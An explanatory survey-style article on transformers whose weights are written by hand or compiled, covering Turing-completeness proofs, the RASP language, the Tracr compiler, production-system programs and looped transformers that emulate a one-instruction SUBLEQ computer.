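# Hand-built and looped transformers that provably execute programs

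## What it means for a transformer to run a program

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns a sequence of symbols into numbers, applies a fixed series of arithmetic operations to them, and produces an answer or a prediction. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, often number in the billions. They normally come from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Nobody picks the individual values or knows beforehand what method of computation they will carry out together. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

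Instead of training a transformer, a person can write its weights by hand, or a compiler can produce them from a program's source code. The result is a hand-built (or compiled) transformer. Its builder can prove which program it carries out because the builder put the program there. A few facts about the architecture make this possible.

### The parts of a transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The second vector is needed because attention, described below, does not otherwise depend on the order of the tokens. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that without position vectors, its version of the transformer gives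 the same output for any two strings with the same proportions of symbols, such as "abab" and "aabb".

After the embedding step, the network keeps one running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. This is convenient for someone building a transformer by hand, because a few coordinates can serve as a variable that one layer sets and any later layer can use.

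Attention moves information between positions. Each position has a query, a key and a value. For each query, the network takes the dot product with every key to get scores, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Attention can be seen as a lookup by content, where the query describes what to look for and the best-matching key determines which value is returned.

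A lookup by address works too. Suppose position j has the key (j, j²) and some other position wants the contents of cell t. It issues the query (2t, −1), and the score at position j comes to 2tj − j², which is largest exactly where j equals t. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, analyse this pattern under the name of table lookup. Take five cells that hold 7, 2, 6, 1 and 4, and a request for cell 3:

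| Cell | Contents | Score | Softmax weight | Softmax weight, scores × 10 | Hard attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.208 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.564 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.208 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.0000 | 0 |

Real transformers use the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. No weight is exactly 0 or 1 unless the network masks positions out, so the lookup returns a blend. Here it returns about 4.12, where the right answer is 6. Multiplying the scores by ten brings the result to 5.9996, which is close enough for many purposes. Hard attention gives all the weight to the best-matching position, or shares it equally among positions that tie, and returns 6. Most of the early proofs assume hard attention. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention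 is Turing Complete*, call the choice crucial to their argument because it lets the network access a specific position. The assumption has some basis in practice. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) cites observations that trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions.

The other half of a layer, the feed-forward block or MLP, does the calculating. It takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. It does this separately at every position, using the same weights and no information from other positions. A wide enough block can approximate practically any function of its input, but small blocks are useful too. Yang and colleagues give one that corrects the error softmax introduces when the looked-up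 value should be a bit. If ReLU(x) means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the formula 2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾) turns anything below ¼ into 0 and anything above ¾ into 1, so 0.93 becomes 1.

One layer amounts to a round of lookups followed by a round of local arithmetic. A programmer who chooses the weights can compute a lot with these two operations.

### One program or any program

A transformer can run a program in two senses. It may have one fixed program compiled into its weights, such as a program that sorts whatever numbers it receives, in which case each new program needs a transformer with different weights. Or its weights may hold an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. The input then contains both the program to run and its data, so the same transformer can run all of these programs without a change to its weights.

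In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction between "one-model-one-task" and "one-model-many-tasks". For the latter, they prove that there is a single finite transformer that can compute every computable function on any input, given a finite prompt for that function. The prompt encodes a program in a small language with two tapes of bits and instructions to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump depending on the current bit, or halt. The network cannot have memorised all computable functions, since there are infinitely many of them and its weights are finite, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers to unlimited inputs.

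Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, build a more practical interpreter. The input sequence, which they compare to a punchcard, holds the instructions, the memory and a scratch area, and the network works through the instructions one at a time. The number of layers depends on what a single instruction requires, so a longer program needs a longer input but not a deeper network.

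The two senses overlap in one case, because an interpreter is a program and can be compiled. The 2019 proof by Pérez and colleagues constructs a separate transformer for each machine it simulates, with vectors that get longer as the machine has more internal states. Applying this construction to a universal machine, which can simulate any other, produces an interpreter. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this route and avoid it only because writing out the network would be cumbersome. Whether a transformer is an interpreter therefore depends on which program its weights encode. If a trained language model correctly predicts the output of a function written after its training, it cannot have that function in its weights, so it is doing something an interpreter does, at least for that function.

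### Layers, loops and generated tokens

A loop in an ordinary program may run ten times or ten million, depending on the input, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and applies each of them once. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) observes that a transformer iterates along its depth rather than along the input, so the programming language the paper introduces to describe transformers has no loops whose length depends on the input.

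Each extra layer gives a transformer another round of lookup and arithmetic, but it also adds weights, and the number of rounds is still fixed before the input arrives.

A looped transformer feeds its output back in as input and runs the same layers again, as many times as the computation needs. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) show that repeating layers can substitute for adding more. They trained small networks to add lists of three-digit numbers. On lists of 32 numbers, a one-layer network got essentially nothing right, while a twelve-layer network got everything right. A single layer applied twelve times reached 99.6% with a twelfth of the larger network's weights. Addition of this kind apparently needs many steps but few parameters.

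The remaining source of steps is repeated token generation, which chatbots use. A language model generates a token, appends it to its input, and runs again on the longer sequence. If the tokens record intermediate results, each run can continue from where the last one stopped. When a model does this while answering a question, it is usually called chain of thought. Saunshi and colleagues also regard it as a loop, with one token produced per pass, and they prove that a looped transformer can reproduce T steps of it in T loops.

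A looped transformer and one that generates tokens can need different numbers of steps for the same computation. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a computation as a graph in which each operation comes after the ones it depends on. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, but four of them can happen at once, then two, then the last. A loop can perform each round in a single pass, so the number of passes grows with the depth of the graph (three rounds here). Generated tokens take the operations one by one, so their number grows with the size of the graph (seven). However, the bound that Xu and Sato prove on the size of the looped network also grows with the number of operations, while their bound for the token-generating network does not. Generating tokens also adds new positions, which gives the computation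 more memory and leaves a record that a person can read, whereas a loop keeps its intermediate state in vectors.

### A short history

Proofs that neural networks can compute anything computable are older than the transformer. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag gave one in the 1990s for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. In 2019, Pérez and colleagues showed that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which has a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The full journal version followed in 2021. That year, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, which lets people write transformer programs without handling matrices. In January 2023, Giannou and colleagues published their looped transformers, and Lindner, Kramár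 and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights as a laboratory for interpretability research. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, solved an open problem by proving that transformers with softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine when they generate tokens.

The network in the 2019 construction works very differently from a conventional computer because it never stores the Turing machine's tape. At each step it outputs a vector that records the machine's state and the symbol under the head. To produce the next vector, one layer applies the machine's rule table, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. The next layer works out the head's new location from the history of its moves. The last layer finds the most recent step at which the head stood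 on that cell and copies the symbol the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, the network uses the original input or a blank. Three decoder layers and one encoder layer are enough for any Turing machine. However, the proof needs numbers of unlimited precision, and the result provably fails with fixed precision.

### Existence and discovery

All of these results are existence proofs. They show that some setting of the weights computes a given function, but not that training would find that setting. Training can fail to do so even on very simple tasks, such as parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers have written down softmax transformers that compute parity, yet *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers* reports that transformers do not learn it in practice. The hand-built solution is delicate because, as Yang and colleagues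 note, the gap between its outputs for "odd" and "even" shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

Builders of these networks mostly acknowledge that a hand-built construction doesn't show that training would find the same weights. Giannou and colleagues find it conceivable that large language models use similar internal subroutines, but warn that their way of designing weights has nothing in common with how real models get theirs. Lindner and colleagues make the true but weak claim that compiled weights "could, in principle, be learned". Impossibility proofs, however, do apply to trained models, because training cannot find weights that compute a function if no such weights exist.

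To learn what training did find, researchers have to look inside the trained network. Elhage and colleagues liken this to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary. Researchers usually look for a circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Their main tool is the causal intervention, in which they change a value inside the network and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, activation patching, as three runs. For example, to test whether an attention head carries the value of the variable x in a short piece of code, a researcher runs the model on code that sets x to 3 and saves the internal values, runs it again on code that sets x to 5, and then repeats one of the runs with that head's output swapped in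 from the other. If the printed answer switches between 3 and 5 accordingly, the head matters for carrying x. If the answer doesn't change, either the hypothesis is wrong or another part of the network compensates.

A circuit's wiring is weaker evidence of which program a network runs than it may seem. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one simple copying task from five language models of different sizes, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits were wired differently but were nearly interchangeable in function. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the performance. So a trained network wired differently from a hand-built one may still run the same program, and a comparison has to test what the parts compute.

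People who study trained networks are interested in hand-built transformers because they are the one case where the source code is already known. They raise the questions of what a transformer can execute when its weights are chosen freely, what training makes it do, and whether answering one of these questions makes the other easier to answer.

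## Programs for a single pass: RASP and the Tracr compiler

Weiss and colleagues introduced the language RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. Its operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so a finished program implies how many layers and attention heads to use. A head performs one attention lookup, and a layer can run several heads in parallel. A RASP program describes a single pass through the network, which receives the whole input at the start and produces an output of the same length.

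### The language

For an input of n symbols, a RASP program works with sequences of n values, one for each position, and with n × n tables of ones and zeros. The program starts with two sequences. `tokens` holds the input symbols, and `indices` holds their positions. For "abcd", these are (a, b, c, d) and (0, 1, 2, 3). The two sequences represent the token and position vectors that a transformer starts from.

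Element-wise operations, which correspond to the feed-forward block, compute a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, `indices + 1` gives (1, 2, 3, 4), and `tokens == "a"` gives (true, false, false, false).

Moving information between positions takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equal" or "less than". It returns a selection matrix with a row for each query and a column for each key, containing 1 where the comparison holds and 0 elsewhere. `aggregate` takes this matrix and a sequence of values, and averages the values in the selected columns for each row. Suppose the keys are (0, 1, 2), the queries are (1, 2, 3) and the comparison is "key less than query". The rows are then 100, 110 and 111, and aggregating the values (10, 20, 30) gives (10, 15, 20).

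A selection matrix represents an attention pattern, and a select-aggregate pair represents a head. The averaging matches hard attention that splits its weight equally among tied positions. When a row selects a single position, `aggregate` copies the value there unchanged, so it can move letters as well as numbers. When a row selects nothing, `aggregate` returns a default value such as 0. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions, as in a real attention head.

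The last operation, `selector_width`, counts the ones in each row of a selection matrix. A program can build it from the other operations.

Strictly speaking, each of these names denotes a function that takes an input and returns a sequence or a matrix, so the same few lines of RASP work on strings of any length.

### Reversing "abcd"

To reverse a string, each position has to fetch the symbol at the opposite end:

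```
mirror = length - 1 - indices
flip   = select(indices, mirror, ==)
output = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first line needs the length of the input, which a transformer has to work out. An attention head can do it by averaging. Every position selects every position and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. For "abcd" the average is 1/4, and an element-wise operation takes the reciprocal to get 4. Subtraction then gives `mirror` = (3, 2, 1, 0). The second line compares these queries with the position numbers and produces the following selection matrix:

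| Query position | Mirror value | Key 0 (a) | Key 1 (b) | Key 2 (c) | Key 3 (d) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | d |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | c |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |

Each row selects one position, so the third line copies the letters across and the output is "dcba".

### Counting the letters of "hello"

The RASP program `selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))` finds how often each letter occurs. Every position selects all positions with the same letter, and `selector_width` counts them. For "hello", the result is 2 at each "l" and 1 at every other position.

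Attention can't directly count the positions it selects, because its weights always add up to one. An average of ones is 1 whether the head selects two positions or twenty. The solution is to put a neutral symbol, written § here, at the start of the input and have every row select it too. The head then averages a sequence that is 1 at § and 0 at every letter. If a row selects w letters, the average is 1/(w + 1), and an element-wise operation converts that to w.

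| Query | § | h | e | l | l | o | Average | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Without the § column, this is the selection matrix of the original program. If the input has no neutral symbol, the first letter can serve instead, but the program then needs a second head to check whether that letter should itself be counted. For the "h" of "hello", the first head gives 1/1, which becomes a count of 0, and the second head adds the missing 1. Weiss and colleagues speculate that the separator tokens many trained heads attend to may sometimes help with this kind of counting.

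### Reading the size off a program

Each `aggregate` becomes a head, which must go in a later layer than anything it depends on. An element-wise operation goes in the earliest layer where its inputs are ready. Two aggregations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selection matrix. In the reversal program, the final aggregation depends on the aggregation that finds the length, so the program needs two layers with one head each. Counting letters needs one layer, with one head if § is present and two if it isn't.

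Weiss and colleagues apply these rules to harder tasks:

| Task | Layers | Most heads in a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 2 | 1 |
| Count each letter, with § | 1 | 1 |
| Count each letter, without § | 1 | 2 |
| For each letter, count the distinct letters that are equally frequent | 2 | 2 |
| Sort the input | 2 | 1 |
| List the distinct letters by frequency | 3 | 2 |
| Check brackets of one type | 2 | 1 |
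| Check brackets of any number of types | 4 | 2 |

To sort a string, each position first counts the symbols smaller than its own, plus any equal symbols at earlier positions. This count is the index where its symbol belongs in the sorted string. For "cab" the counts are (2, 0, 1). In the next layer, each position selects the symbol whose count equals its own index, which produces "abc".

With one type of bracket, the first layer computes a running balance of opening minus closing brackets, and the second checks whether it fell below zero at any earlier point. Several types are harder because a string such as "([)]" can balance and still be invalid, so the program must match each closing bracket to its opening bracket. It computes how deeply each bracket is nested, then numbers the brackets at each depth from left to right. In "([])" the depths are (1, 2, 2, 1) and the numbers are (1, 1, 2,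 2). A closing bracket matches the opening bracket at the same depth whose number is one lower. The number of layers and heads does not depend on the number of bracket types. Weiss and colleagues present this as the first demonstration that transformers can recognise these languages in full, since earlier constructions handled only simplified versions.

Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues designed one of those earlier constructions by hand for a looser task, in which each type of bracket must balance separately, so "([)]" counts as correct. Their description specified which dimension of the network held each partial result. The RASP version takes 23 lines, and the RASP compiler produces the same architecture from it, with two layers and three heads.

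In 2020, Ofir Press and colleagues found that moving feed-forward blocks towards the bottom of the network made language models worse, while moving attention there made them better. RASP's rules about order may explain this result, because element-wise operations can do little before the first aggregation, when each position has only its own symbol to work on.

The numbers in the table are upper bounds, since another program for the same task might be smaller. Showing that no smaller network can do the task requires a separate argument. Weiss and colleagues attempt one against "efficient" transformers, in which each head considers only some of the n² pairs of positions. Sorting by comparison takes at least on the order of n log n operations, and they conclude that a variant limited to n log n pairs loses expressive power. But by itself, this bound could only count against variants that fall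 below n log n pairs, and even those might do some of the comparing in their element-wise operations.

Layer and head counts also leave out the width of the feed-forward blocks. RASP permits any element-wise operation because a wide enough feed-forward block can approximate it. A program could therefore multiply each letter's code by a different power of some large base and average the results, which packs an entire word into one number. A single element-wise operation could then compute any function of the word, so the network would need only one or two layers. However, the feed-forward block could need to be far wider, since a lookup table for every ten-letter word would have 26¹⁰ entries, or about 141 trillion. The counts in the table are informative because the element-wise steps behind them are simple, mostly arithmetic and comparisons. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026)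 also gives a width limit of about twice the number of variables in the program for C-RASP, a more restricted relative of RASP.

### From program to weights

The compiler that Weiss and colleagues provide stops at a plan of the network. It lists the heads, their layers and what each one reads, but it doesn't produce the matrices. Tracr does. Lindner and colleagues demonstrate it with a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

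```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx" the output is (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2).

Tracr begins by tracing the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, every operation is a node, and the arrows show which results each operation uses. Tracr then works out which values each node can take, which is possible because the user must fix the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. If the input has at most four symbols, for example, the fraction can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. The inferred set includes every value that can occur, and may include some that never do.

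The compiler then translates the nodes one at a time, using a library of hand-designed blocks. An element-wise operation becomes a small feed-forward block. A selector becomes the matrix that compares queries with keys, and the matching `aggregate` becomes the matrix that reads the values and writes the result.

Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers. A transformer alternates attention and feed-forward blocks in a fixed order, and no block can run before its inputs exist. Finding the smallest arrangement is a hard combinatorial problem, so Tracr uses the longest path from the input to each node as a guide and then merges blocks that can run in parallel. The layout is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary. Merging allows a program that computes the fractions of opening and closing brackets and subtracts one from the other to compile to the same number of layers as the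 "x" program, because the two fractions don't depend on each other.

In the fifth stage, Tracr gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others. That subspace is reserved for the variable throughout the network, so one result can't corrupt another. Up to this point Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, whose coordinates have readable labels such as `tokens:a`. The last stage converts the Craft description into ordinary weight matrices for a decoder, the kind of transformer that language models use, but without the usual normalisation of the residual stream.

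The compiled "x" network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input, including a constant coordinate that is always 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `fraction`. The program needs one feed-forward block followed by one attention head. Since each layer starts with attention, the network has two layers, and the first attention block and the last feed-forward block do nothing. Under Weiss and colleagues' rules, this program would fit in one layer, apparently because a simple function of a single input symbol counts as part of the embedding.

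### Encodings and the beginning-of-sequence token

The programmer has to choose between two ways for Tracr to store a variable. A categorical encoding gives each possible value its own coordinate and sets the current value's coordinate to 1 and the rest to 0. If the possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the value 2 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). A numerical encoding stores the value itself in a single coordinate.

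The choice affects what the network can do with the variable. A feed-forward block can look up categorical values in a table, and Tracr's attention blocks accept only categorical queries and keys. Numerical values are better suited to averaging. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, but a head that averages their categorical vectors gets half of each, which does not encode any value. A head can therefore read categorical values only if it never attends to more than one position. For numerical functions, the feed-forward block approximates the result by sorting its input into narrow ranges, which Tracr places around the values it has already inferred.

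Compiled networks use softmax attention. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1 and the others a score of 0, then multiplies all scores by 100, so an unselected position gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a selected one. Multiplying the scores by ten in a table lookup works the same way, but the larger factor here makes the error so small that it hardly matters.

RASP allows a row to select nothing, but softmax still makes a real head put its weight somewhere. Tracr therefore requires every input to start with a beginning-of-sequence token and gives it a score of ½. After the multiplication, a selected position scores 100, the beginning-of-sequence token 50 and the rest 0, so the token gets nearly all the weight only when no other position is selected. For `selector_width`, Tracr raises the token's score to 1 so that every row includes it, and it then serves the same purpose as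 § in the letter-counting example. Lindner and colleagues introduced the token for practical reasons but note that trained models sometimes use theirs in a similar way.

### Where the language and the network part ways

RASP lets a programmer combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", and Weiss and colleagues say that the language prevents anyone from writing a program that a transformer can't express. Tracr shows that some of these combinations are hard to implement. Suppose a head should attend to positions that satisfy condition A or condition B. Adding the two scores gives 1 to positions that satisfy one condition and 2 to those that satisfy both. After multiplication by 100, the positions that satisfy both take practically all the attention weight, although "or" should treat all these positions alike. Adding the scores does work for "and", which should select only the positions with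 a score of 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the conditions involve separately stored variables, no attention matrix produces "or" except in very limited cases.

An earlier feed-forward block can get around this by combining two variables into a pair, which a single condition can then test. However, the number of possible pairs is the number of values of one variable times the number of values of the other. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program breaks ties with an "or" that uses both the symbol and its position. With 100 symbols and 100 positions, a categorical encoding of the pairs needs 10,000 coordinates, although RASP still reports two layers with one head each. Lindner and colleagues left general combinations out of Tracr and rewrote the programs that used them. Their sorting program adds a small multiple of the position to each key, so that no two keys are equal. With such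 changes, they compiled a program for every task that Weiss and colleagues had described.

A successful compilation proves that a transformer can do a task by giving its weights, which also show exactly how many layers, heads and dimensions are enough. It doesn't show that this is the only way to do the task, and the task alone doesn't determine which program a network runs. For example, *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that both detect an "a" followed by a "b". One applies a single joint rule, while the other computes "the previous letter is a" and "the current letter is b" separately and then combines them.

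A RASP program works on inputs of any length, but each compiled network, and so the proof, covers inputs only up to a maximum length, because the network's encodings list the possible positions. Current language models also differ from the transformers Tracr targets. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that they normalise the residual stream, encode positions differently and often lack the constant terms that Tracr uses in feed-forward blocks.

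The largest omission is still the loop whose length depends on the input. For example, a program might need to find the value of a from a list of assignments in which a equals b, b equals c, and so on until one variable equals a number. Each select-aggregate pair can follow only one link in this chain, so the programmer has to set a maximum chain length in advance. An interpreter written in RASP would likewise have a fixed limit on how many instructions it could run. *ALTA*, a later language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr, adds loops partly for this reason.

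### A language for decoders

RASP also assumes that every position can attend to the whole input, whereas in a decoder, the kind of transformer that language models use to write text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Tracr has an option to compile programs with this restriction, but some programs stop working under it. For instance, a position in the middle of a string can't find the string's length by averaging over all positions if the later ones are hidden.

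Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, start from text generation instead. Their Production System Language (PSL) follows an older tradition in AI and cognitive science, in which a program is a list of rules, called productions, that each have a condition and an action. Every position in the text has named variables, such as its symbol and the part of the sentence it belongs to. If one position satisfies the condition relative to another, the action copies values from the first to the second or sets new ones.

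The main test program learns a pattern from one example. The prompt shows that "john loves mary" becomes "mary hugs john", then gives "sue loves bill", and the network continues with "bill hugs sue". One group of productions parses the prompt. One of them marks "loves" as a fixed part of the pattern because it occurs in both "john loves mary" and "sue loves bill", which leaves the names as slots to fill. A second group writes the answer. When a slot contains several words, one production finds the last word the network wrote in the new sentence and copies the word that follows it there.

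Each production compiles to one layer with a single head and no feed-forward block. The query lists the variable values that the condition requires, and the keys list the values at each position. All values are categorical, so the dot product counts how many of them agree, and a position matches only if they all do. If several positions match, the head takes the leftmost by default. If none match, nothing changes. To overwrite a variable, the head adds the new value with weight 2 to the old value, which has weight 1, and a normalising step keeps only the value with the larger weight. In Tracr, by contrast, each variable keeps its own subspace and no later step overwrites it.

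The pattern program has about 30 productions, and the compiled network has 3,936 coordinates at each position. Smolensky and colleagues tested the network on nine varied prompts and on the first 1,000 examples from each of four test sets, which included unfamiliar symbols and longer patterns. The network made no mistakes. Since it runs a program its builders wrote, the result mainly confirms that the program and the compilers are correct.

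The network also differs slightly from a standard decoder. When it moves to a new position, it carries over all the variables from the previous one, whereas a language model passes on only the token it has just written, as the new position's starting input. The production that recognises "loves" as fixed also has to look ahead from the first sentence to the second, which a decoder's attention doesn't allow.

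Unlike RASP, PSL has loops. A programmer can mark a group of consecutive productions as a repeat block, and the network repeats the corresponding layers until nothing changes or some other condition holds. The parser uses this to spread a label rightwards through a prompt of any length, one position at a time. With repeat blocks, PSL can express any computation. Smolensky and colleagues show this by translating each instruction of a Turing machine into five productions and putting them all in one block. They also build a universal version that reads the machine's instruction table from the input and needs only five layers, repeated until the computation ends.

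## Looped transformers that emulate a processor

A Turing machine moves along its tape one cell at a time, so even a simple addition can take many steps. An ordinary processor can go straight to any memory address. Its program is a list of instructions, and a program counter stores the address of the instruction to run next. Giannou and colleagues designed their looped transformer to work this way. In each pass, it fetches one instruction, carries it out and updates the program counter.

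### Program and data in one table

The network works on a table of numbers with n columns, one for each position in the input sequence. Some columns form a scratchpad, which holds the program counter and the values currently in use. Others are memory for the program's variables. The remaining columns each hold one instruction.

Every memory and command column also contains its own address in binary, with −1 in place of 0. In a table with eight columns, an address has three bits, so the label of column 5 (101 in binary) is (+1, −1, +1). The dot product of two labels is the number of bits on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. Column 5 scores 3 with itself, 1 with column 4 (100) and −3 with column 2 (010). A lookup can therefore find the right column because an address always scores highest with its own label. The keys (j, j²) in the earlier lookup example use only two numbers,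 but those numbers grow with the table. Binary labels keep every entry at ±1 and slowly get longer as the table grows, reaching ten bits for 1,024 columns.

The program counter also has to increase by one after most instructions. Each bit of a sum depends only on the two numbers' bits at that position and to its right. Giannou and colleagues use this to show that a feed-forward block with one hidden layer can compute all the bits of the sum at once.

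### Reading and writing

Suppose the scratchpad contains a pointer (an address stored as data), and the network has to copy the contents of that address into the scratchpad. The attention head uses the same matrix for queries and keys, and this matrix picks out the pointer in the scratchpad column and the address label in every other column. If the pointer is the address of column 5, the scratchpad column and column 5 have identical queries and keys, so the scratchpad column matches itself exactly as well as it matches column 5. Softmax splits the attention equally between them, and the head returns the average of the two columns' contents.

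The feed-forward block corrects this. If the old scratchpad value is s and the average is m, then s + 2(m − s) is the value in column 5. For example, if the scratchpad holds −1 and column 5 holds +1, the average is 0, and −1 + 2(0 + 1) gives +1. The correction must not affect the rest of the table, so every column has a marker bit that is 1 in the scratchpad and 0 elsewhere. Where the marker is 0, the block adds a large negative number before applying ReLU, which makes the correction zero.

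Writing uses the same attention pattern. The match is mutual, so column 5 also receives the average of its own contents and the scratchpad's. This time the feed-forward block applies the correction only outside the scratchpad, which replaces the contents of column 5 with the scratchpad's value. Every other memory column matches only itself, so its average equals its old contents and the correction leaves it unchanged.

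Softmax still introduces a small error into each read and write. The network limits this error by multiplying the scores by a factor that needs to grow only with the logarithm of the table's size. A feed-forward block at the end of the pass can then round away the remaining error, since every exact entry is −1, 0 or 1.

### Choosing the next instruction

A program must be able to jump to a different instruction when some condition holds. Giannou and colleagues' design jumps when a number x is zero or less. It computes the branch flag as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), which, for whole numbers, is 1 if x is zero or negative and 0 if x is positive.

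The machine stores numbers as bits in the standard two's complement form, where the leftmost bit has a negative place value. In four bits, 1110 means −8 + 4 + 2, or −2. The flag should therefore be 1 if the leftmost bit is 1, which makes the number negative, or if all the bits are 0. A feed-forward block can test for both conditions.

Another block then chooses between the next address in sequence and the jump target. For each bit of the address, it computes

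2·ReLU(next − flag) + 2·ReLU(target − (1 − flag)) − 1,

where "next" and "target" are the corresponding bits of the two addresses, written as ±1. When the flag is 1, the first term is always zero and the formula returns the target's bit. When the flag is 0, the second term is zero and it returns the bit of the next address.

### A computer with one instruction

These operations are enough for a computer whose only instruction is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program continues at instruction c, and otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. Since every instruction is a SUBLEQ, each command consists of three addresses.

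Other operations have to be built out of subtractions. To add 1 to a number, for instance, a program subtracts a cell that holds −1. Giannou and colleagues prove that SUBLEQ can compute anything computable, given unlimited memory, by translating programs for a Minsky machine into SUBLEQ. A Minsky machine is a simple model of computation that can compute anything computable if its registers have no size limit. It has two instructions. One adds 1 to a register and translates to one SUBLEQ instruction. The other subtracts 1, or jumps if the register already holds zero, and translates to five. Any particular network has a fixed number of columns and a fixed number of bits per integer, so its memory is limited, like a physical computer's.

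| Step | Layers |
|---|---|
| Copy the current instruction to the scratchpad | 1 |
| Copy the numbers at a and b, using one head for each | 1 |
| Subtract | 3 |
| Write the result to b | 1 |
| Compute the branch flag | 1 |
| Choose the next address | 2 |
| Round the numbers | 1 |

The subtraction takes three layers because the network negates one number and then adds. To compute 3 − 5 in four bits, it flips the bits of 5, turning 0101 into 1010. It adds 1 to get 1011, which is −5, and then adds 3 (0011) to get 1110, which is −2.

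The steps in the table add up to ten layers, but Giannou and colleagues count nine, with two heads, apparently because the layer that reads the numbers also does part of the subtraction. Turkcan (2026) divides the work slightly differently in *Loom* and counts ten layers for the same machine.

The machine also needs a way to stop. The last instruction of every program subtracts a cell holding 0 from a cell holding −1. The result is still −1, so the program jumps to c, the address of this instruction. Further passes repeat it without changing anything.

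### Why longer programs don't need more layers

The program counter determines which column the first layer reads, so the same layers can run instruction 3 and instruction 3,000.

A longer program takes up more columns, which need longer addresses. The table has 8·log₂(n) + 3N + 1 rows, where n is the number of columns and N is the number of bits per integer, so doubling the number of columns adds only eight rows. Running time depends on how many instructions the program executes, because each one takes a full pass through the network. A loop that repeats a million times takes at least a million passes, even if the program fills few columns.

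### More powerful instructions

SUBLEQ programs for practical tasks would be very long. Giannou and colleagues therefore generalise the instruction to one they call FLEQ:

```
mem[c] = f(mem[a], mem[b])
if mem[flag] <= 0, go to instruction p
```

The builder chooses a set of functions in advance, and each instruction specifies which one to use as f. The inputs can be single numbers, vectors or matrices. Each function is a small transformer with its own heads and its own part of the scratchpad. The network copies the inputs to the chosen function's part and later copies the answer back.

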